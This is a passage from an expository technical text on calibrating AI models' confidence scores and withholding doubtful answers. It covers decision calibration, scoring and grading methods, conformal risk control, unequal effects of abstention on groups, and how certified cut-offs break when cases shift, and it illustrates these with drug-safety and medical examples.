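A developer who knows roughly who will use a system can calibrate it for them. Zhao, Kim and colleagues proposed this in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) for systems that assign probabilities to many possible answers, such as a list of diagnoses. Perfect calibration is impractical for these systems because the data required grows exponentially with the number of possible answers. Their alternative, *decision calibration*, requires that for each user in a named class, the average loss calculated from the probabilities matches the average loss the user actually suffers. No user in the class could then do better by switching to another member's decision rule. If a developer published the class, a hospital could check whether its own losses fit.

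Zhao and colleagues also used the idea to work out who can rely on an ordinary confidence score. Calibrating the score of the most likely answer is enough for people who either accept that answer or say "I don't know", as long as every wrong answer is equally bad for them. This is true of the student but not of a dermatologist. Even if a system's 90% confidence that a lesion is a harmless mole is calibrated, the dermatologist still needs to know how much of the other 10% is melanoma rather than another harmless condition.

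Zhao and colleagues' recalibration method searches for the payoffs that expose the largest errors in the probabilities. It groups the cases by the action chosen under those payoffs, measures the average error for each action, shifts the probabilities to remove it, and then searches again. They tested the method on images of skin lesions in seven categories, using a classifier that was about 90% accurate. Before recalibration, the actual loss for a hospital deciding whether to treat was generally much larger than the hospital would have calculated. Afterward, the two almost matched. In a test with 500 randomly generated sets of payoffs, decisions improved only slightly, so the main benefit was knowing the loss in advance. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) showed that decision calibration doesn't need much data but is computationally inefficient. The permitted error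 is also a fraction of the user's largest loss, so a tolerance of 0.01 would allow the machine's estimate to be off by about 10 per case.

A system can pass the test for a user and still mislead that user about some answers. Suppose the 0.95 user acts on a set of answers. A quarter of them have a score of 99% but are right 90% of the time, and the rest have a score of 96% but are right 99% of the time. The average score and the share of right answers are both 96.75%, so the user correctly expects to gain 0.35 per answer. Rejecting the answers with the higher score would raise the average gain over the whole set to 0.6. Adding someone with a threshold of 0.98 to the class would expose the problem, because that person would act only on the answers with a score of 99%.

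Without that extra information, the 0.95 user can't safely do better than trust the scores, because the 96% answers could be the overrated ones. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*. They consider a cautious user who knows only which calibration tests a system has passed. Many patterns of error could be consistent with those tests, and the user picks the rule with the best average result under the worst of them. If the system has passed no tests, the user ignores it. The best rule switches abruptly to taking the forecasts at face value once the system passes one test for each available action. Each test checks that the forecasts leading to that action are correct on average.

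If a developer has run only a weaker test, such as checking that scores between 90% and 100% are correct on average, a cautious user should act on the average for that range and ignore differences within it. Kiyani and colleagues tried a cautious rule of this general kind on staffing decisions for a bicycle-hire scheme and on housing investments. Under ordinary conditions, it earned about 2% and 4% less, respectively, than taking forecasts at face value, which are fairly small losses. When the researchers constructed outcomes to hurt the face-value rule as much as the calibration test allowed, the cautious rule offered modest protection, earning about 5% and 7% more.

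### When the users are unknown

The developer of a general-purpose model can't list everyone who will act on its answers. In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) looked for a measure that protects all of them, and first showed that a good accuracy score doesn't. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. Suppose half of the events happen, and a forecaster who always says 0% or 100% is right 80% of the time. That forecaster's Brier score is 0.2, which is better than the 0.25 of someone who always says 50%.

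Suppose a user can bet on each event at nine to one, gaining 0.9 if it happens and losing 0.1 if it doesn't, or take the opposite side. With the 50% forecasts, the user always bets on the event and gains 0.4 on average. With the forecasts that have the better Brier score, the user gains 0.3 on average, because the forecaster sometimes rules out events that then happen. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that every scoring rule of this type has the same weakness, so a developer can't protect all users by optimising for any one rule.

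Their own measure, *U-calibration error*, is the most that any user could lose by following the forecasts instead of always acting on the overall frequency of the event. They restrict payoffs to between −1 and 1, since otherwise the worst loss would have no limit. With that restriction, U-calibration error is at most four times the calibration error, so a low calibration error keeps this loss small for every user.

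However, a system can be safe for everyone without being well calibrated. If half of all answers are right and every score is 50%, the calibration error is zero. Moving each score very slightly towards the truth, by a different amount each time, can't hurt any user. But every score then occurs only once, so the share of right answers at that score is either 0% or 100%, and the calibration error rises to about 0.5, while the U-calibration error stays low. The U-calibration error is also fairly easy to check, because a check that covers only users with a single threshold, one threshold at a time, finds at least half of the worst possible loss.

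The drawback is that acting on the overall frequency is an easy rule to beat. Suppose the overconfident model also gives calibrated scores of 98% on four tenths of its cases and 80% on the remaining half. The 0.95 user gains 0.24 per case from the 98% answers and loses 0.1 from the 99% answers. Someone who knew only that 88% of all the answers were right would withhold every one and gain nothing. The 0.95 user is 0.14 ahead by this comparison, which doesn't count the avoidable loss of 0.1. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) is part of an effort to find stricter measures that would limit the harm from miscalibration for any user and that developers could still estimate from a small sample.

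### Answers that contain many claims

These results cover questions with a single right-or-wrong answer or a fixed list of possible outcomes. A two-page review of a patient's medication might make 40 separate claims. If each is 98% likely to be right and the errors are independent, the whole review has only a 45% chance of being free of errors. If errors always occur together, the chance is 98%, and if they never do, it is 20%. All three figures are possible even when the score for each claim is perfectly calibrated. Similarly, Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a question has several possible outcomes, the probability of each can be well calibrated on its own while some users still lose heavily.

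A perfectly calibrated 45% probability that all 40 claims in a review are right would be of little use to most readers. A nurse who needs one dose from the review wants to know whether that dose is right. A doctor who plans to follow all of it might tolerate a wrong date but not a wrong dose. The stakes vary between readers as well as between claims, since Jeffrey's doctor and vet could both be reading the same document. A system could in principle report a probability for every combination of right and wrong claims, but 40 claims have about a trillion combinations, and no developer could collect enough cases to calibrate them all.

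Some faults, such as the misleading omissions that Relins and Birks describe, don't belong to any claim, so no claim's score can reflect them.

Long answers often express confidence in words such as "probably" instead of numbers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) represents each such phrase as a spread of probabilities, because readers attach different probabilities to the same phrase. Its method rewrites answers with hedges that better match the system's reliability. This improved calibration by up to 58% in tests on five open models, including GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B-IT, but the tests used questions with short answers that were either right or wrong. In a medication review with 40 claims, the method would have to work on each claim separately, and a reader would face 40 hedges of varying strength.

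Scoring only the few claims that an action depends on, each separately, would be more practical. But then the system, or whoever configures it, would need information about what the reader is going to do.

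## How systems score their answers and withhold doubtful ones

Selective prediction depends on a confidence score and a cut-off, but language models have no standard score. Developers can compute one in at least five ways, and the same answer can score high by one method and low by another.

### Where the score comes from

The score that takes the least computation uses token probabilities. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and at each step it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. If a model answers a drug question in three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, their product is 0.68. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so developers usually take the geometric mean instead, which is 0.88 in this example. For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability of the chosen option.

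Token probabilities measure how predictable the wording is, which is only loosely related to whether the answer is right. If a model splits its probability evenly between "safe" and "harmless", each answer scores about 0.5 even though both mean the same thing. Self-evaluation reduces this problem. The developer shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability of the token "true" as the score. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, list self-evaluation among the existing methods.

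Many companies don't reveal their models' token probabilities, but a developer can still ask any model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. The number may depend partly on the request's wording, so researchers often try several versions.

Scoring an answer by agreement takes more computation. The developer asks the same question many times, with some randomness in the model's choice of tokens, and counts how often the answers match. If eight out of ten match, the score is 0.8. For free text, a second model can group answers that imply each other. *Semantic entropy* measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups, by adding up −p ln p for each group's share p. Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, an eight-to-two split has 0.50, and an even split between two groups has 0.69. Lower entropy means higher confidence.

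A *probe* is a simple formula that uses a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to predict whether an answer is right. To fit the formula, researchers record the activations for a set of questions and check the model's answers. Scoring a new answer then takes almost no computation, but the developer needs access to the activations and a supply of checked answers. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, avoid the need for checked answers by generating as few as two responses to each practice question and training the probe to predict whether the responses agree.

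### Three ways to grade a score

Suppose a model answers ten drug questions. It scores five of its answers at 90%, and four of those are right. It scores the other five at 60%, and two of those are right.

The gap between scores and results is 10 points for the first five answers and 20 points for the others, so the expected calibration error is 0.15. Real scores take many different values, so researchers first group similar ones into bins, and the number of bins somewhat affects the calculated error.

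For the Brier score, a right answer at 90% adds 0.1² = 0.01 and a wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81. At 60%, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The ten values add up to 2.25, so the Brier score, which is their average, is 0.225.

Neither number directly shows how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, which is usually measured by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is how often that bet wins, with a tie counted as half a win. The example has six right answers and four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer scores higher in 12 pairs and ties in 10, so AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

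The next table compares these scores with two alternatives for the same ten answers.

| Scores | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60%, as above | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 60% for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% and 40% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The constant 60% is perfectly calibrated but uninformative, like the constant 95% for drug answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) warns about this problem, and it happened in *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026), which compared ways of training a 30-billion-parameter model to state its confidence. One method reached a calibration error of 0.023 but an AUROC of only 0.508, while another had almost the same calibration error, 0.022, and an AUROC of 0.797.

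AUROC has the opposite weakness, because a model can inflate all its scores by the same amount without changing it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points this out and describes the measure as less useful for deployment. That is true for a user who compares the score with a decision threshold, but a developer who sets the cut-off by checking past answers only needs the ranking. A cut-off of 90% on inflated scores can select the same answers as 80% on accurate ones.

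### What recent tests found

Zollo and colleagues compared most of these scores on nine open reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters, using mathematics and general-knowledge questions. These are averages over 36 combinations of model and question set:

| Score | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, whole response | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
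| Token probabilities, final answer only | 0.296 | 0.297 | 0.622 |
| Stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| Agreement among 100 responses | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |
| Probe trained on agreement, five responses per question | 0.084 | 0.159 | 0.708 |
| Probe trained on checked answers | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 |

Agreement was by far the best at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it required 100 responses to every question. Stated confidence did poorly even though Zollo and colleagues had picked the best of ten prompts. The probes' low calibration errors come partly from a step that adjusts the scores after training. The same step reduced the calibration error of ordinary token probabilities to 0.069, but their AUROC stayed at about 0.65. Poor calibration is therefore fairly easy to repair, unlike poor ranking.

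Larger models state their confidence more accurately. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, such as which word comes fifth in a chapter of a Harry Potter book. Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than random guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last with 0.367. GPT-5 improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard effort, but scored 0.121 at high effort.

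The paper emphasises that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. The evidence for this is weak because its Brier score matches that of the top-ranked model to three decimal places. The Brier score also improves with accuracy, so it doesn't isolate calibration.

Harder work can still produce inflated estimates of success. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (August 2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. After they removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's average estimate was 62%, but it solved nine, or 10%. The calibration error was 0.51.

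The AUROC, however, was 0.71. The model solved four of the 17 problems with estimates of 75% or more, and five of the other 70. A mathematician could use these estimates to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict how many the model would solve. Even their usefulness for ranking is uncertain, because the model solved only nine problems, several of them with the same argument.

The model made those estimates before it started work. Finlay and colleagues argue that confidence measures different things before and after reasoning. A model can at first only estimate how often it would solve the question over repeated attempts, but after reasoning it can also consider the answer it reached. Their training method therefore has the model give both estimates. It rewards the first for being close to the share of the model's attempts that succeed, and the second for being close to 1 if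 this attempt was right and 0 if it was wrong.

On mathematics questions, this training cut the calibration error of a 7-billion-parameter model's second number from 0.208 to 0.028 and raised its AUROC from 0.64 to 0.81. The best method that asked for only one number had a calibration error of 0.059. For the 30-billion-parameter model, simpler methods did about as well. On other kinds of questions, the smaller model's confidence rose during reasoning by an average of 5 points when its answer was right and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong, so reasoning gave it a little information about its mistakes. Training the same model only to get answers right raised its accuracy by about three points but lowered its AUROC to 0.50.

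### Coverage and selective risk

*Coverage* is the share of cases that a system answers, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers. In the ten-answer example, answering every question gives a coverage of 100% and a selective risk of 40%. With a cut-off of 90%, the system answers half the questions, and its selective risk falls to 20%.

The trade-off forms a curve on a graph with coverage on the horizontal axis and selective risk on the vertical axis. At the right-hand end, the system answers everything, so the height of the curve is its ordinary error rate. Raising the cut-off moves the system to the left. The curve then falls if the score is useful, because the system withholds wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones, and stays flat if the score is useless. In the ten-answer example, a perfect score would bring the curve to zero at 60% coverage, once the system had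 withheld the four wrong answers.

For high-stakes decisions, the left-hand part of the curve matters most, because only the most confident answers have a chance of being reliable enough. AUROC can hide problems there, since it averages over the whole ranking. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found such a problem with semantic entropy when Qwen3-4B answered trivia questions. A large group of answers had almost zero entropy, meaning that every sample agreed, but many of those answers were wrong. No cut-off on entropy can separate these errors from the right answers in the same group. Similarly, a model that has learned an outdated fact about a drug may repeat it every time.

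With entropy-based scores alone, Ministral-8B had to withhold nearly all its answers to biomedical questions to bring the error rate down to 15%. Phillips and colleagues combined entropy with a probe trained on checked answers. The two scores were only moderately correlated, so each caught errors that the other missed, and together they could meet stricter error targets. The combination generally helped across four models and three question sets. However, adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably help on the hardest medical questions, where the probe was less accurate. All four models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest models.

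A low selective risk also doesn't mean that every answer is good enough to act on, because selective risk is an average over all the answers given, while the decision threshold applies to each one. Suppose a system gives the pharmacist 600 answers that are 99% likely to be right and 400 that are 80% likely. The overall error rate is 8.6%, which is below the 10% implied by a threshold of 0.9. But if each correct answer gains 1 and each error loses 9, the first group gains a total of 540 and the second loses 400, so the pharmacist would do far better with only the first group.

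### Choosing a cut-off with a guarantee

Developers can set a cut-off by trying several on past cases and keeping the lowest one that meets the target error rate, but a cut-off may pass by luck, especially if they try many. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, gave an algorithm that allows for this. It starts from a target error rate instead of costs because they thought meaningful costs were often too hard to work out, as with an autopilot that hands control back to the driver.

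1. The developer collects labelled cases that played no part in training the classifier, and chooses a target error rate and a small probability, δ, that the guarantee may fail.
2. The algorithm sorts the cases by confidence score and tries the middle score as a cut-off. It counts the cases answered, n, and the errors among them, e.
3. It calculates an upper bound, b, on the true error rate. This is the rate at which e or fewer errors in n answers would have a probability of only δ/k, where k is the number of cut-offs it will try. In symbols, b solves Σ C(n, j) bʲ(1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ/k, with j running from 0 to e.
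4. If b is below the target, the algorithm tries a lower cut-off, which answers more cases. If not, it tries a higher one. Each try halves the remaining range, so 5,000 cases need only 13 tries.

The bound can be well above the observed error rate. With a single cut-off and δ = 5%, four errors in 100 answers give a bound of about 9%. With k cut-offs, dividing δ by k makes each test stricter, so the chance that any bound is wrong stays below δ.

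Geifman and El-Yaniv tried this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with a classifier that was wrong about 6.5% of the time. They asked for an error rate of at most 1% with δ = 0.1%. The system answered 79% of the test cases and got 0.9% of those wrong.

The number of labelled cases needed rises steeply with the stakes. If a system makes no errors in n answers, the bound b on its error rate satisfies (1 − b)ⁿ = δ. For one preset cut-off and δ = 5%, showing an error rate below 10% takes 29 answers with no errors. Showing a rate below 0.1%, as the dispensing machine would need, takes about 3,000, or about 4,700 if one of them is wrong. Searching over 13 cut-offs raises the number to more than 5,500, even with no errors.

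*Conformal risk control*, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, limits an average loss and works for errors that come in degrees. Suppose a system lists possible interactions for each patient, and the loss is the share of the patient's real interactions that the list misses. Making the system more cautious lengthens the list, so the loss can only fall or stay the same. The method picks the least cautious setting at which

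(n × average loss on n labelled cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the target and B is the largest possible loss. In effect, it adds one imaginary case with the worst possible result. With 99 patients, B = 1 and a target of 10%, the losses may add up to at most 9.

The proof relies on *exchangeability*, which means the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 cases. The new case's expected loss is then no more than the average loss over all n + 1. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on finding growths in images of the gut, with a target of missing at most 10% of each growth's area. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it missed 9.9% on average.

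Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm limits the chance that the developer gets a cut-off whose error rate exceeds the target, whereas conformal risk control limits the average error over all the cut-offs that different samples of labelled cases might have produced. A particular cut-off from conformal risk control may therefore be worse than the target. Both guarantees require labelled and future cases to come from the same population, so neither covers a new drug or an unfamiliar kind of patient.

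Abstention also complicates conformal risk control, because making a system more cautious can raise its selective risk, the error rate among the answers it gives. This can happen when the system withholds an answer that was right. Lin and Dong address this with a running total. With a target of 10%, each wrong answer adds 0.9 and each right answer subtracts 0.1, so nine right answers offset one wrong one, and the system meets the target when the total is zero or less. But withholding a right answer raises the total, which violates conformal risk control's assumption that more caution never increases the loss.

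*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes two repairs. One replaces each case's loss with the worst value it would have at any stricter cut-off. This is useless for abstention, because right answers would subtract nothing to offset wrong ones, and the system would withhold everything. The other applies the same idea to the average loss, but its guarantee is only approximate and improves as the sample grows. Lin and Dong use the second one. In tests on two small models with a target error rate of 15%, the error rate was 14.3% on conversational questions and 13.8% on medical ones, and the systems answered 46% and 59% of the questions, respectively. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) proves that a guarantee is also possible if adding or removing one labelled case barely changes the result.

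### How much a system has to withhold

Some targets require a lot of abstention however good the score is. Let μ be the error rate when the system answers everything, α the target and p the coverage. The errors among answered cases can make up at most αp of all cases. The withheld cases make up 1 − p, and at best every one of them would have been an error. So

μ ≤ αp + (1 − p).

Rearranging gives the minimum abstention:

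1 − p ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

To cut its error rate from 24% to 10%, a system must withhold at least 0.14/0.9, or 15.6%, of its answers. Out of 1,000 answers, 240 are wrong. If its scores perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, the system could withhold 156 wrong answers and no right ones, leaving 84 errors in 844 answers, or just under 10%. With real scores, it also withholds some right answers, so it has to withhold more than 156 in total to reach the target.

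The dispensing machine has a base error rate of 5% and a target of 0.1%, so it must withhold at least 4.9% of its answers. That share is manageable, but it is hard to find a score that picks out almost exactly the wrong answers, and then to collect enough labelled cases to prove that it does.

In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) uses this bound as a first check before any tuning, then tests how often a guarantee is achievable. The tests covered six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and eight datasets, on tasks such as finding names in text, answering questions and extracting data into a fixed format. Combining these with up to six scores and several targets of 20% or less made 716 configurations. For each one, Kotte started from the strictest cut-off and lowered it step by step, stopping at the first that failed a statistical test. This procedure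 allows a 10% chance of a false certificate and doesn't require the selective risk to fall steadily.

The simplest test certified 51 of the 716 configurations. A test that accounts for how much the losses vary certified 72, and one based on a betting game certified 80, or 11%. The certificates Kotte issued were trustworthy. With the betting test, one of 409 failed on new data across five repetitions.

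Most of the successes came from easy tasks. The average error rate ranged from 3% for data extraction to 80% for one set of factual questions. The betting test certified 72 of the 88 configurations where losses varied little, but only 8 of the other 628. Even with a target of 40%, only 13% of the question-answering configurations and 28% of those for finding names could be certified.

In the example with a 24% base error rate, which comes from these tests, Qwen2.5-72B was finding names in news text. Withholding 15.6% of its outputs could in theory have met a 10% error target, but Kotte reports a certificate at 25%, which is higher than the model's error rate with no abstention. Kotte had only token-probability scores for this model, and on this task those scores had an average AUROC of about 0.54 across the models tested, barely better than chance. Agreement among ten samples reached 0.71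 and was the best score on seven of the eight datasets.

The 11% is not the chance that a developer today could get a guarantee, because many of the configurations share the same model and data, and the models are small or old by late 2026 standards. Error rates fell with size, from 49% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 36% for the 14-billion-parameter one, and a lower error rate makes every target easier to meet. But Kotte's larger point, which doesn't depend on the age of the models, is that the tasks with the most errors are the hardest to certify and also the ones where users most need a guarantee.

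### Unequal effects on groups

Withholding doubtful answers can lower the average error rate and still make things worse for some people. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this on five datasets of images and text. In one, the task was to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat this condition with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then misses patients who have fluid but no tube, the ones who may still need a diagnosis.

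Abstention may not help these patients, because the classifier can be confidently wrong about them. Suppose it classifies 100 untreated patients, 60 correctly and 40 incorrectly, and is highly confident in 20 of the correct answers and 30 of the incorrect ones. If it answers only when it is highly confident, it gets 20 of 50 patients right, so its accuracy for this group falls from 60% to 40%.

In the experiments, withholding answers raised average accuracy on all five datasets. For the group with the lowest accuracy, the results were mixed on three of them, including the X-rays. In a task to identify celebrities' hair colour from photographs, that group's accuracy fell as the classifier withheld more answers. In a language task, every group improved, but unequally. When the classifier withheld half its answers, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the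 next worst. Jones and colleagues calculated that the worst group would have done better if the classifier had withheld the same numbers of right and wrong answers but chosen them without regard to group.

One remedy was to train classifiers to be about equally accurate for every group before they withheld any answers. Abstention then improved accuracy for all groups. This training requires knowing which group each case belongs to, which many datasets don't record.

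Another remedy is to set a separate cut-off for each group. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested this on school science questions, with a target error rate of 10%. The groups were easy, medium and hard questions, so the study shows how the method works but not how it would affect different groups of people. With one cut-off for all questions, the system exceeded the target error rate in up to 47% of trials when the mix of difficulty levels changed. The single cut-off still failed when the researchers used a different model to judge difficulty.

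Their method divides δ among the groups, as Geifman and El-Yaniv divide it among cut-offs, and tries the cut-off for the most specific group first. In 500 trials without a change in the mix, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B never missed the target. But the method reduced coverage from 85% to 48% for Qwen3-4B and from 70% to 48% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Part of that improvement may come from a weak comparison. Even without any change in the mix, the single cut-off missed its target in 9% to 11% of trials, when only 5% was permitted. The method picks the best of 100 cut-offs without making each test stricter, and chance errors in the test data also count as failures. These are more likely causes of the misses than the small number of labelled cases, which Salem and colleagues blame, because the statistical bound already allows for that number.

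Each separate cut-off also needs its own labelled cases. At a 10% target, 29 right answers in a row might be enough for a group. At the dispensing machine's 0.1%, each group would need about 3,000, so 20 groups of patients would need about 60,000, and there may not be 3,000 patients with a rare condition. Even if every group has the same error rate, the system will withhold more answers for the groups it performs worst on, so those patients will wait more often for a person to decide.

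## What happens to these guarantees when the cases change

A certified cut-off depends on new cases resembling the labelled ones. This resemblance can fail in at least three ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

In *covariate shift*, the mix of questions changes but the right answer to any given question stays the same, as in the move from common tablets to intensive-care medication lists.

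In *label shift*, the base rates change. Suppose a model catches 95% of dangerous pairs and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. In a clinic where 1% of pairs are dangerous, 10,000 pairs produce 8,915 "safe" answers, of which five are wrong. That error rate, 0.06%, is within the dispensing machine's 0.1%. On a ward where 10% of pairs are dangerous, the same model gives 8,150 "safe" answers for 10,000 pairs, and 50 of them are wrong, an error rate of 0.6%.

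*Concept shift* occurs when the right answer to a question changes. For example, a regulator might warn against a drug combination that doctors have prescribed for years. If a pharmacist then asks the model the same question as before, it gives the same answer with the same confidence score, but that answer is now wrong.

An operator can often notice the first two kinds of shift without checking any answers. In the example, the model would flag 18.5% of pairs on the ward, compared with 10.9% in the clinic. Concept shift may leave the model's inputs and outputs unchanged, so finding it requires new checks against an up-to-date reference.

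### How a harder mix breaks a cut-off

Suppose the target error rate is 5%. At the chosen cut-off, a system answers every easy question and half the hard ones. Of these answers, 2% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones are wrong.

| | Cases | Answered | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test: easy | 800 | 800 | 16 | 2% |
| Test: hard | 200 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Test: all | 1,000 | 900 | 36 | 4% |
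| Ward: easy | 200 | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| Ward: hard | 800 | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| Ward: all | 1,000 | 600 | 84 | 14% |

The system passes the test and then misses its target by a wide margin, although neither the model nor the cut-off has changed. This happens because its scores are too high for hard questions. If the scores were calibrated separately for easy and hard questions, and the system answered only when the score was above 95%, answers at each score would have an error rate of 5% or less, so the target would hold for any mix of easy and hard questions.

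The single cut-off that Salem and colleagues tested in July 2026 became unreliable after a milder change. When the share of hard questions rose from a third to half, Qwen3-4B's average error rate rose from 7.0% to 9.9%. The average was still within the 10% target, but nearly half of the trials exceeded it.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia and colleagues (2019) tested image classifiers on pictures with increasing blur, noise and other damage. Accuracy and calibration both got worse. Using undamaged pictures to adjust the models' confidence scores gave little protection against heavy damage, while averaging the predictions of several separately trained models worked better.

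### Moving cut-offs to new questions

Kotte set cut-offs on one dataset and used them on another without recalibrating, for instance going from one collection of trivia questions to a different set of factual questions. Error rates exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 transfers. But the models were wrong on 40% to 84% of the new cases, so meeting the target would have required withholding between a third and four fifths of the answers, even with a score that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones. The result shows that an old guarantee can be badly wrong on a much harder task, but it is weaker evidence about moderate changes.

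*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of changes on small models that choose from a list of options. The researchers certified score cut-offs for a 10% error rate on six familiar tasks, then tested three training runs of each model on nine altered or unfamiliar test sets. When the score was the probability of the top option, Qwen3-0.6B exceeded the 10% target in 15 of 27 tests and Qwen3-4B in five. When the score also used the lead over the second option and the number of options, Qwen3-0.6B exceeded the target in five tests and Qwen3-4B in three. The runs share test questions, so the 27 tests are not independent.

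On some datasets, the smaller model was unreliable even when it was most confident. Its most confident 5% of decisions were wrong 30% to 60% of the time on bank customers' requests with 77 possible categories and on financial news with 20. In another test, the researchers removed the correct option from the list, so every answer was wrong. Their full system still answered about 60% of the time with either model. A drug checker that can only choose between "safe" and "dangerous" has a similar weakness when the right response is that nobody knows.

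An old cut-off can also be too strict. Salem and colleagues took a cut-off set on a hard multiple-choice exam and applied it to the science questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered 29% of them, compared with 70% when the cut-off was set on science questions, and two other models answered none. When they transferred a cut-off between two open question sets, from NQ Open to TriviaQA, the system again answered nothing. Salem and colleagues conclude that cut-offs don't transfer between such tasks. But the system still answered nothing when they set the cut-off with up to 500 labelled TriviaQA questions, so it is more likely that these small models and their scores could not support a 10% error rate on that task.

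The direction of the change in cases also matters for calibration. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) learned a correction for Llama-3.1-8B's overconfident scores on school mathematics problems, which the model answered correctly 82% of the time. On a harder version of the problems, where the model's accuracy was 35%, this correction lowered the calibration error from 0.62 to about 0.41. But a correction learned on the harder problems raised the error on the easier ones from 0.17 to about 0.36.

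The correction learned from easy problems was probably too small for hard ones, and the correction learned from hard problems was probably too large for easy ones. Applying the smaller correction to hard problems counts as an improvement, but it is the more dangerous error because a user would still trust far too many wrong answers. Applying the larger correction to easy problems would mainly lead the user to reject correct answers.

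### When confidence stops ranking the answers

Moving a cut-off or lowering inflated scores doesn't help if right answers no longer score higher than wrong ones. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, November 2026) reports such a case. The study gave Qwen2.5-32B 500 questions from each of three medical sets and scored each answer by the gap in probability between the top two options. The AUROC was 0.78 on US licensing-exam questions and 0.89 on a broader set. On specialist questions with ten options, it was 0.506, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

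Guessing explains part of the drop. The model got only 14.8% of the specialist questions right, and random choice would get 10%. If it guessed at random on the questions it couldn't answer, about 47 of its 74 right answers were luck. No score can separate lucky guesses from wrong ones in advance, so even a score that perfectly separated guesses from other answers would have reached an AUROC of only about 0.68.

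That excuse doesn't cover larger models, which She and colleagues asked to state their confidence on 200 questions from each set:

| Model | Exam accuracy | Exam AUROC | Specialist accuracy | Specialist AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.5% | 0.869 | 57.5% | 0.614 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.0% | 0.842 | 45.0% | 0.538 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 87.0% | 0.815 | 31.0% | 0.532 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.0% | 0.542 | 41.0% | 0.408 |
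| Kimi-K2.6 | 91.0% | 0.461 | 30.5% | 0.493 |

The first three models lost most of their ability to rank answers. The other two had little of this ability to begin with, which suggests that their stated confidence was already a poor score. The exam figures are also imprecise, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro made only eight mistakes in 200 questions.

The study aimed to determine when a model should look up documents before answering. On the specialist questions, looking up documents every time raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy from 14.8% to 26.0%, and no confidence cut-off did better. The pharmacist's equivalent is to check every answer in the database when the cases are unfamiliar, however confident the model is.

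### Reweighting old cases

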